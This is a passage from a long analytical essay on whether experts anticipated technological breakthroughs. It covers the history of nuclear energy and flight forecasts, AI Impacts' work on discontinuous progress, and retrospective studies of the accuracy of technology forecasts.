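| 1903 | Frederick Soddy, chemist | The earth is a storehouse of explosives, possibly awaiting a detonator |
| 1922 | Francis Aston, physicist and chemist | Releasing atomic energy may become humanity's greatest achievement |
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | Release is inevitable, perhaps soon, perhaps after a century |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | It will come, but after travel to the moon |
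| 1934 | Albert Einstein, physicist | The effort is fruitless, according to a newspaper headline |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, physicist | Scientists will learn to set off explosive chain reactions |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | The goal seems more remote as knowledge advances |

When the Associated Press asked American scientists about Rutherford's remark, three agreed with him, including Isidor Rabi of Columbia University. But H. H. Sheldon of New York University was unwilling to believe that the discovery of new principles had ended. Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators in California, was unsure of ultimate success but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". Because scientists disagreed, quoting only Rutherford or only Vernadsky can misrepresent how well the profession anticipated nuclear energy.

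The optimists were right that nuclear energy existed and that releasing it would matter enormously. Hardly any of them gave a date, so their forecasts are hard to score. Haldane predicted that people would reach the moon before they released nuclear energy, but Fermi's reactor ran 27 years before anyone walked on the moon.

Nobody in the collection foresaw that nuclear energy would come from splitting heavy atoms. Badash and colleagues find no speculation about it, although physicists already had measurements showing that it would release energy. From 1934, Fermi's group in Rome split uranium by firing neutrons at it, but thought they were probably making new, heavier elements. Laboratories in Berlin and Paris also split uranium and interpreted their results in much the same way. When Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, among the products in December 1938,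 they called their conclusion a "drastic step" against all previous experience in nuclear physics.

Expertise may have made the pessimism worse. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington publicly wondered whether people would one day release the energy that powers the stars, but in 1935 he called its practical use "a dream for idle moments". Bohr gave his discouraging forecast less than three years before Hahn and Strassmann's discovery. Both men were learning in more detail why the known methods failed, but that knowledge was of little use in judging a method nobody had found.

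### Szilard's chain reaction

Reports of Rutherford's talk annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, and he began looking for a way around the problem. His answer was the neutron, which has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If each nucleus that splits releases two neutrons, and each of those splits another nucleus, the number of splits doubles at every step. After 80 doublings the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's arithmetic no longer applies, because the reaction itself produces the neutrons that split more nuclei.

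Ord writes that Szilard had this idea the morning after Rutherford spoke, but notes in a footnote that people dispute the date and how much of the puzzle Szilard had solved. There is firmer evidence from 1934, when Szilard applied for a British patent on a neutron chain reaction. He later assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. This is good evidence that he thought a chain reaction possible and foresaw a military use. But he didn't know which element would work, and the application doesn't show that he thought success likely, because a patent costs little compared with what a working chain reaction could be worth.

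Aird thought this direct connection made Rutherford's error less surprising, since the forecast had helped cause its own failure. One reader replied that it made the case stronger, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the idea. The reader added that if denials regularly had this effect, experts would be most wrong about the things they ruled out most firmly. Aird conceded that his point was probably weaker than he had thought.

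Both of them may have overrated the connection. Szilard's idea had no practical use until someone found a suitable reaction, and Hahn and Strassmann found one while trying to identify some puzzling radioactive substances. They would presumably have found it even if Rutherford had said nothing. Szilard was also not quite alone in having the idea. According to Badash and colleagues, the Soviet theorist Lev Landau said in 1934 that all anyone would need was a neutron reaction that released more neutrons.

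### Fermi's ten per cent

After the discovery of fission, Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. In early 1939, Fermi told him that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

The account of this conversation is also a recollection, from Szilard's reminiscences, published only after his death in 1964. He had a motive to remember himself as the one who saw the danger. Yudkowsky describes the same forecast as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. He also believes Fermi said a year later that useful power was fifty years off, but admits he has lost the citation, so the second remark is weak evidence.

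Aird objects that Fermi's estimate of ten per cent may have been reasonable and that he was just unlucky, which only a larger, unbiased set of his forecasts could settle. An outcome given a ten per cent chance carries 3.3 bits of surprise, much less than the word "remote" suggests.

Several readers thought this missed the point. One argued that a forecaster who privately believes 10% and publicly says "remote" misleads listeners just as much as one who gets the probability wrong. Measured in bits, the surprise of the chain reaction was 3.3 for Fermi, at 10%, and 6.6 for a listener who took "remote" to mean 1%, so half of the listener's surprise came from the choice of word. Aird replied that bad communication has a remedy that bad judgement lacks, because a listener can ask for a number, as Rabi did. This is true, but newspaper readers can seldom ask.

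The same critic added that even a well-calibrated 10% shows how hard the forecast was. Fermi knew as much about neutrons as anyone, yet he thought a chain reaction was probably impossible. He did not yet know whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to sustain the reaction. Within a few months, experiments in New York and Paris showed that it releases more than one. Fermi did some of those experiments himself despite his doubts, and by December 1942 he was running the first reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

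### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The evidence for Wright's remark is even weaker, because it comes from a speech he gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, when he was already famous. He said that ten years earlier almost everyone had given up hope of flying, and admitted telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years.

Aird suggests three other explanations for the story. Wright may have invented it to make his achievement seem more remarkable, his memory may have changed over seven years, or he may have spoken out of frustration without intending a forecast. A critic pointed out that Aird had no evidence for any of these. Hindsight bias would tend to make Wright remember being more optimistic than he was, so his memory of doubt is slightly more credible, as it was for the mathematicians who recalled thinking Fermat's Last Theorem was out of reach.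 But Wright told the story in an after-dinner speech, which gave him a reason to make it entertaining.

The brothers' actions are better documented. They kept working after their disappointing glider trials of 1901, and in March 1903 they applied for a patent on their method of controlling an aircraft, nine months before their first powered flight that December. However discouraged Wilbur was in 1901, by early 1903 he evidently thought the work was worth protecting.

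If Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" was a real forecast, its surprise depends on what he meant. As the median of a constant-hazard model, it implies a 2.7% chance of flight within two years, or 5.2 bits of surprise. If he meant that flight could not come sooner, the surprise is infinite. But the remark was a private complaint to his brother, so it has no definite probability and is weak evidence of how far to trust experts' public forecasts.

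Ord also refers to a "staggering list" of eminent scientists who thought that heavier-than-air flight was impossible or decades away. He gives no examples, but Yudkowsky links to a list of quotations. Aird checked the first and last of these. The first seemed genuine. For the last, he found only websites that quoted it for inspiration without giving a source. Two checks are too few to show how many of the other quotations are real, but they are a reason to be careful with such lists.

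### The secrecy of the Manhattan Project

Yudkowsky observes that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima in August 1945. The American government had hidden the work, which contributed to the public's surprise but not to Rutherford's or Wright's.

Suppose two equally good physicists in 1940 each give an atomic bomb a 10% chance of existing by the end of 1945. One joins the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, and after the successful test of July 1945 is 95% sure that the world will soon hear about it. The other learns nothing new and stays at 10%. When the news comes, it carries 0.07 bits of surprise for the first and 3.3 for the second. This difference measures how much the government concealed and is not evidence that experts forecast badly.

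Before the secrecy began, anyone who read a newspaper could have learned that a bomb might be possible. Badash and colleagues write that it was common knowledge in 1939 that such a weapon had come closer. Atomic Insights' *Myth Buster* introduces an article on atomic energy that the *New York Times* printed on 22 October 1939, eleven days after President Roosevelt learned of Einstein's letter about uranium. Aird wrote that he knew of no clear evidence on whether people outside the project would have thought a bomb impossible or many decades away, but the record from 1939 offers a partial answer. Physicists that year generally thought a weapon was possible but distant, and their main mistake was to expect that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation.

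The public had more reason to be sceptical. In 1903 newspapers had claimed that an ounce of radium could power a car around the world, but nothing of the kind followed. A reader who had seen such stories for 36 years could sensibly have ignored another in 1939, even though physicists had by then found something that worked.

Once the Manhattan Project was under way, very few people knew its purpose, and most of its own workers did not. Harry Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president in April 1945, though he had been vice-president for less than three months. But Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own nuclear weapons programmes, and Soviet leaders knew about the German and American work. The group that knew or suspected was therefore small, but somewhat larger than Yudkowsky implies. He also guesses that while Fermi's reactor was running, anyone outside the project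 "probably" still felt that nuclear energy was fifty years away. This doesn't fit the governments that were trying to build bombs themselves.

At least one physicist inferred from the secrecy that leading physicists were working on a nuclear weapon. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet researcher who had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet programme. A member of the public could not have made the same inference, because it depended on knowing which papers should have appeared. Even Flyorov could tell only that a project probably existed, not how close it was to success. The economist Armen Alchian later made a similar inference from share prices, which he used to identify a secret ingredient of the hydrogen bomb.

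### Cases chosen because the experts were wrong

Aird's most serious criticism would apply even if all the anecdotes were accurate. Yudkowsky and Ord wanted to show that experts make mistakes, so they probably chose cases where experts had. Aird argues that such a search would succeed almost equally well whether experts were right 99% or 1% of the time.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Among 1,000 recorded denials by experts, there would be ten wrong ones if experts were right 99% of the time and 990 if they were right only 1% of the time. A writer looking for four wrong denials could find them in either case, so finding them is almost no evidence of how often experts were right. It would be much stronger evidence if four denials drawn at random all proved wrong, because the chance of that would be one in 100 million if experts were right 99% of the time.

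Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had used the same few stories. He thought this might be weak evidence that clear failures are hard to find, but admitted that he hadn't looked for others. One reader objected that critics can always find an excuse for a particular forecast, such as secrecy, poor sourcing or bad communication, and that the average expert forecast of the twentieth century was probably no better documented. Aird partly agreed. If present-day experts state their forecasts just as vaguely, the excuses don't make those forecasts more useful.

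Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of technological trends at AI Impacts, made the best case for learning from chosen examples, pointing out that they are informative if the set they come from is small. If history contains only 100 technological advances as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and both of these surprised almost the whole world, then at least 2% of such advances did. This figure is a minimum because nobody has checked the other 98, and it depends on how many advances belong on the list. It is too low to support Yudkowsky's claim that surprise is the usual case, but it may be high enough to justify Ord's caution about risking lives on a denial. Kokotajlo suggested next taking the advances that researchers had selected for breaking a measured trend and checking how many had surprised experts at the time.

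## Whether sudden jumps in performance came as surprises

To follow Kokotajlo's suggestion, a historian needs a list of sudden advances chosen without regard to whether they surprised people. AI Impacts had already made one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) collected data on measured trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and looked for discontinuities, meaning progress that came many years earlier than extrapolation would have predicted.

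### Measuring a jump in years

The size of a discontinuity, in years, is

(new value − last value) ÷ (past progress per year) − (years since the last value).

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 extra units would have taken 100 years. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the technology had instead been growing by a steady percentage, the same calculation would work with logarithms.

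The size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to earlier progress. Between about the year 800 and 1942, explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to 1.85 times its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts puts them about 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend, but on a straight line they would be 3.8 million years ahead. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a steeper curve that also fits the trend.

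Because of this problem, the researchers also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which were of more than a century. Only ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century.

Some famous advances did not produce large jumps. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was not ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, although that trend covered only two years of earlier results. Penicillin did not put the existing decline in American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of trend. Most of the jumps, 73 of 88, were in the 16 trends that tracked features such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, which are seldom the main purpose of the work. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, so a record-breaking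 jump doesn't guarantee that anyone will profit.

The list also has a selection effect. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers started with about ninety suggestions of advances that might have been discontinuous. They found some by searching for images of abrupt graphs, and Hsu reports that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. They warn that their sample is heavily skewed towards large jumps. The finding that 32% of the trends had a robust jump of over a century is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

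*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a rougher study, tried to avoid this bias by looking at 50 technologies chosen more or less at random. It concluded that between 4 and 12 of them (8% to 24%) had a big discontinuity at some time in their history, based on quick personal judgements rather than measured trends. One reader thought 24% was reasonable for a technology's whole history, but pointed out that the chance of a jump at any particular moment is much lower. AI Impacts makes a similar argument about human-level AI.

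### The Atlantic telegraph

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic was by ship. The record speed had risen from about 11 knots in 1841 to 14 in 1856, or roughly 0.2 knots a year. The telegraph cable that then carried messages between Ireland and Newfoundland had a speed equivalent to about 455 knots for a message of 140 characters. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts this as a jump of 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the earlier trend is treated as exponential, the jump is about 200 years.

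Few newspaper readers could have been astonished that someone had laid a telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The American businessman Cyrus Field had been promoting the idea for four years, and in 1856 the Atlantic Telegraph Company raised £350,000 from investors to pay for it. The British and American navies lent ships. The company's attempts were widely known, though a sensible observer might have doubted that the next one would work, because the cable had broken in 1857 and again in June 1858.

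The trends that AI Impacts studied had, on average, one robust jump of more than a century's progress per thousand years. A forecaster who knew only the speeds of ships might therefore have given such a jump a 0.1% chance in 1858, and would have been surprised by 10 bits when it happened. Someone who had followed the expeditions and gave that summer's attempts a one in four chance would have been surprised by only 2 bits.

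The cable's poor performance was also predictable. In 1854 and 1855 William Thomson, a Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, worked out how a signal travels along an undersea cable. The copper core and the surrounding seawater store electric charge on either side of the insulation, so a sharp pulse at one end arrives as a slow swell at the other. If *r* is the cable's resistance per mile and *c* is its capacity to store charge per mile, the voltage *v* at distance *x* and time *t* obeys

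∂²v/∂x² = *rc* ∂v/∂t,

which is also the equation for heat spreading along a metal bar. It follows that the delay grows with *rc* times the square of the length. A cable of 2,000 miles has 100 times the delay of a 200-mile cable of the same design. Thomson's remedy was to use more copper, which reduces *r*, and thicker insulation, which reduces *c*.

Wildman Whitehouse, the company's electrician, publicly rejected the law of squares, and the company used a thinner cable than Thomson wanted. A 98-word message from Queen Victoria took more than sixteen hours to send. Whitehouse tried to force signals through with about 2,000 volts, which probably destroyed a cable that already had manufacturing faults, and it failed within weeks. The project's backers correctly foresaw that a cable was possible and what people would use it for, but the company mostly followed Whitehouse on the technical route,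 where Thomson was right.

A permanent connection took eight more years, mainly because supporters were hard to find after the failure. In 1865 the *Great Eastern* laid more than a thousand miles of a new cable before it broke in mid-ocean. The ship successfully laid a heavier cable in 1866. This cable was so much faster than the 1858 cable that AI Impacts counts another jump, of 1,335 years. But people already knew from the earlier cable that telegraphy across the Atlantic was possible.

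Two of the main beneficiaries of the Atlantic telegraph cable had anticipated its success and committed their own money or work to it beforehand. John Pender, a Manchester textile merchant, was among the investors of 1856 and lost his stake when the first cable failed. He then chaired the firm that made and laid the cable of 1866, and built a worldwide group of cable companies. Thomson joined the Atlantic Telegraph Company's board in 1856 and in 1858 patented a receiver that could detect very weak signals. Royalties from his telegraph patents later made him rich. Other people backed the same project and lost their money, so Pender's success doesn't show that investing in 1856 was a good bet.

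Whether there was a jump at all depends on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was so slow that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) therefore multiplied the amount of information a system can carry by the distance, and found no jump between 1840 and 2015 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. According to a note on the page, it contains uncorrected errors that probably don't affect this conclusion.

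### Jumps that come from steady progress

Some jumps occur because a technology improves steadily but can't set a record until it passes a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic as an example. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But an aeroplane needed a range of some 1,600 miles to make the crossing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, aircraft had become much faster, and the speed record for crossing jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

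People who followed aviation had plenty of warning of a transatlantic flight. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for one before the First World War, and several teams prepared to compete once the war was over. Someone who plotted the range of aircraft could have made a fair guess at the date, although the speed of ocean crossings alone would have shown only a flat line followed by a leap.

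Long-range missiles are an even clearer case of a predictable jump. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start fast enough to cover the distance, at about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic route. The fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 averaged 288 knots. The first missile with the range to cross the Atlantic was therefore certain to beat the speed record by centuries of progress at the earlier rate, and the Soviet R-7 did so in 1957 with a jump of about 500 years. Grace argues that an observer could have predicted this from the rising speed of rockets. She made the argument with hindsight, but it relies only on facts available before 1957.

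### The superconductors of 1986 and 1987

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, in mercury cooled to about 4 kelvin (K), or 4 degrees above absolute zero. Researchers slowly found materials that worked at higher temperatures, and by 1973 the record was 23 K. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the accepted theory apparently implied that superconductors could not work above about 30 K.

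| Year | Record | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 35 K | 26 |
| 1987 | 93 K | 140 |

The superconductor found in 1986 was a ceramic, which made it even more unexpected because most known superconductors were metals and alloys. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who found it at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, put the word "possible" in their paper's title. They had been testing such materials since 1983, so they must have thought success at least conceivable. Most other physicists had not joined the search, which suggests that few of them expected a result, although dated statements by physicists would be better evidence than a ceiling that textbooks described afterwards.

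The second jump was more than five times as large as the first but probably less surprising. The 1986 discovery had already removed the main reason for thinking that higher temperatures were impossible, and laboratories around the world were trying related ceramics within months. The 1987 material had much more commercial promise because it worked above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed.

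Even people who knew about the ceramics would have found it hard to foresee what came next. Grace noticed that in 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change in the rate of progress, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She cautiously suggested that a jump makes further fast progress more likely. Superconductors fitted this pattern at first, as the record rose from 35 K to 133 K between 1986 and 1993, or 14 K a year. At that rate, the next 18 K would have taken about 15 months. But Sabine's Newsletter, which covers science news, reports that the 1993 record for normal pressure stood for about three decades, until researchers in Texas recently reached 151 K.

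### What people could have known about the ten largest jumps

No one seems to have checked systematically how many of the ten robust jumps surprised people at the time. A rough substitute is to list any earlier signs of each one.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years | Sign beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | No record |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Years of construction in London |
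| First Atlantic cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Sale of shares, failed attempts |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The cable of 1858 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Secret German weapon |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Newspaper prize, rival teams |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 132 | Years of construction in New York |
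| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight | About 7,000 | Public speculation, then secrecy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon's crossing | About 500 | Faster rockets, partly secret programmes |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature | 140 | The material of 1986 |

Five of the ten came from projects that the public could watch: the ship, the two cables, the flight and the bridge. Another three were weapons, which governments knew about because they were paying for them. Only the superconductor came from neither a public project nor a state programme, and even that had a year's warning. A large jump in a physical measure usually requires a large project, and the people who finance it almost certainly know about it. This doesn't apply to a theorem, which one person can prove in half an hour, as Cocks did at GCHQ.

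These signs show that people knew somebody was trying, but not that they expected success. To learn whether they did, a researcher would have to look for dated forecasts of each event. AI Impacts planned something similar. Its spreadsheet has a row for each of the 88 discontinuities, with columns for evidence that people anticipated the jump, any clear reason they might have done so, and how many years ahead major governments saw it coming.

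All three columns appear to be empty. Some rows contain a 1, a 0 or a question mark in this part of the spreadsheet, but these seem to belong to a fourth column, about whether the researchers, or whoever suggested the case, expected to find a discontinuity. So AI Impacts designed a direct test of whether sudden jumps surprise people, but did not complete it. The heading of the column on governments also describes its contents as "our guess", so even a full set of entries would have been weaker evidence than letters, budgets and share purchases from the time.

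## How well large collections of technology forecasts did

AI Impacts started from sudden advances and planned to look for earlier forecasts of each one. Researchers have more often collected old forecasts and calculated the hit rate, the share that came true. AI Impacts' plan would have given the coverage, the share of breakthroughs that someone had forecast. People telling anecdotes tend to confuse the two. Futurists' failed predictions of undersea colonies lower the hit rate, while an invention that nobody foresaw lowers the coverage.

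A group of forecasters can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In this invented example with 400 breakthroughs, a cautious group predicts only what seems nearly certain, and a bold group predicts almost anything that seems possible.

| Invented numbers | Cautious group | Bold group |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made | 50 | 1,000 |
| Forecasts that came true | 40 | 200 |
| Breakthroughs that occurred | 400 | 400 |
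| Hit rate (share of forecasts that came true) | 80% | 20% |
| Coverage (share of breakthroughs forecast) | 10% | 50% |

The cautious group's hit rate is four times as high, but it failed to forecast nine breakthroughs out of ten.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list and found that fewer than half had arrived on time.

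*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight experts from industry and universities independently graded each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average grade was 2 or lower. Forecasts about cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers got the best grades. Forecasts about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

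Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field. He thought these forecasts did better because the underlying technologies were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, and those trends were already visible in 1967.

In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay argued that someone who projected the progress of 1966 forward would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Although this seems to contradict the previous view, both can be right, because a forecast with a deadline still counts as correct if the technology arrives early and goes much further than anyone imagined. For example, Kahn and Wiener correctly forecast "pervasive business use of computers", but the computers of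 2000 might still have astonished them.

Muehlhauser used Albright's results to examine how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely by 2000, and that they would accept 90% to 95% of these judgements. This wording is ambiguous, but they called a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably gave each innovation on the main list more than 83%.

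If they gave every innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them arrived, their average surprise was

0.45 × 0.15 + 0.55 × 3.32 ≈ 1.9 bits.

At 83%, the average was about 1.5 bits. Kahn and Wiener's confidence gave them a worse score than they would have got by giving every innovation a 50% chance, which averages exactly 1 bit. In their defence, they wrote that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts on the same list in 1967, so we can't tell how difficult the forecasts were.

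The futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, graded the same hundred forecasts and got a similar result. He judged that 49% had clearly come true by 2000 and that another 25% were close. He checked the list because other futurists had reported much higher scores for their own forecasts. He and his colleagues had put their accuracy at about 67%, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. Forecasters who grade themselves can interpret doubtful cases in their own favor, so the lower figures are more credible.

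### Military technology for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher hit rate. Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts of ground-warfare technology from 1990s works that looked ahead to about 2020, including a news magazine article, a think-tank report, an army study and a novel. Ten senior army scientists graded the forecasts within their expertise, usually as 0 or 1 but sometimes with partial credit, and the average grade was 0.76.

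As in Albright's study, forecasts about information did best. Those about sensing, electronic warfare and command averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, protection and vehicles. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time, even under the stricter of two ways of counting partial hits.

However, the 0.76 depends on a generous test. A technology counted as available if any developed country had tested a finished system, if someone sold it, or if anyone used it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and turned hedged ones into plain claims, so a forecaster who wrote that something was possible if research went well got full credit when it appeared. The test was strict in one respect, because the scientists graded the forecasts two years before the deadline.

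Some of the forecasts were also easy. One from 1996 was for a stealthy cruise missile, but the US Air Force had already introduced one, the AGM-129, in the early 1990s. Other forecasts contradicted each other. Two of the sources forecast that aircraft would carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another forecast no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. An army planner in 2000 who knew that three-quarters of the list would come true still wouldn't have known which of the conflicting forecasts to believe.

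### Trends and expert opinion

The largest of these studies, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), compared forecasting methods for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know which forecasts to trust. The researchers took 761 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. The subjects included population, energy and the economy as well as technology.

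Their test was stricter about timing than Albright's. An event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Overall, 35% of the forecasts succeeded, compared with 37% of those about technology.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 38 | 48% |
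| Judging trends without figures | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 40 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 10 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with eight forecasts or fewer. Mullins concluded that every method beats an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. The data don't support this for expert opinion. With outliers removed, 17% of the 58 expert forecasts succeeded. The statistical test showed only that this rate was not low enough to prove experts worse than guessing, which is not evidence that they are better.

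The comparison is also not a fair test of experts. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 study at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, while half the forecasts from measured trends were United Nations population projections. A city's population is usually easier to predict than an invention, so the gap may be due as much to the subject as to the method.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins worked on, concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The 2018 data contradict the finding about experts. By the time the researchers checked, 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come about at some date, compared with 52 of the 78 based on measured trends. Since nearly all the expert forecasts came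 from the RAND study, their low success rate may reflect one unlucky or overambitious panel.

Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early. But the researchers could calculate an error in years only for the 236 forecasts, out of 423 in the analysis, whose events had happened. A 1964 forecast that a device would exist by 1980 does not count toward the average if the device still doesn't exist, so the method hides many of the most optimistic mistakes.

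### What vague wording does to a score

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives examples of forecasts that nobody can grade with confidence. One from 1964 said a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was plainly wrong, because the level that year was about 370.

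Graders often disagree about vague forecasts. Albright's panel agreed closely about satellite broadcasts to homes but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky 2022) discusses a project that scored predictions by three science-fiction writers. One of them, Robert Heinlein, predicted in 1949 that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The project marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots. When a reader objected, the person who had collected the data agreed to change the mark to "ambiguous", but the reader thought it a complete miss.

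A grader can also misread a vague forecast as predicting something that already existed. The RAND panel of 1964 expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's team suspected that it had misunderstood the panel.

Excluding forecasts that are hard to check can also distort the hit rate. Mullins's researchers could not settle 326 of their 761 forecasts, some for lack of time and others for lack of information. If all of those had failed, the overall hit rate would be 20%, and if all had succeeded it would be 63%. The published rates of 35%, 45% and 76% can't show which group of forecasters was best, because they depend too much on which forecasts were included and how they were graded. The finding that forecasts about computing were right more often than those about other fields is better supported. Albright found this within a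 single collection, as did Kott and Perconti, and in each case the same graders applied the same test to every field.

### Working backwards from successes

A hit rate leaves out technologies that no forecast in the collection predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study, because an enemy may use a weapon that a country failed to foresee. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko writes in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, but that the success of some technologies, such as mobile telephones, surprised even their inventors and promoters.

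Three American projects of the 1960s and 1970s traced successes back to the earlier work behind them and recorded whether the people who did that work had a practical use in mind. Although the projects didn't look for forecasts, these records are evidence about whether those people foresaw how their results would be used.

The Pentagon's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapons systems. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with its predecessor and identified about 700 research contributions that had made the improvements possible. About 91% were advances in technology and 9% were advances in science. Almost all the work had aimed at a recognised need, usually military, and only about 0.3% came from undirected science.

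TRACES, a 1968 study sponsored by the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, through about 340 events. They classed roughly 70% of these as research with no practical mission, 20% as research with a mission and 10% as development.

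The two projects disagreed mainly because the Hindsight teams looked back only about 20 years, while the TRACES researchers looked back 50 years or more. Events without a practical mission were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, mostly too early for Hindsight to count. Similarly, a history of RSA that started in 1970 would include people trying to solve a problem in cryptography, while one that started in 1640 would also include Fermat and Euler, who had no such purpose.

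The time span probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Suppose that looking back only 20 years removed two-thirds of the undirected research from TRACES and none of the directed research. Of every 100 events, 23 undirected and 30 directed ones would remain, so the undirected share would still be 43%, far above 0.3%. The choice of cases must also have mattered. A new weapon that improves on an old one can rely mostly on established science, while the electron microscope depended on fairly new physics. Each sponsor also got a result that favoured the kind of research it paid for.

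Comroe and Dripps (1976) tried to be more systematic in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, then identified 529 key papers behind them. The scientists had shown interest in a clinical use in 59% of these papers and none in the other 41%. But choosing key papers requires a lot of judgement, and Jonathan Grant and colleagues, who revisited the study in 2003, concluded that its method was not repeatable or reliable.

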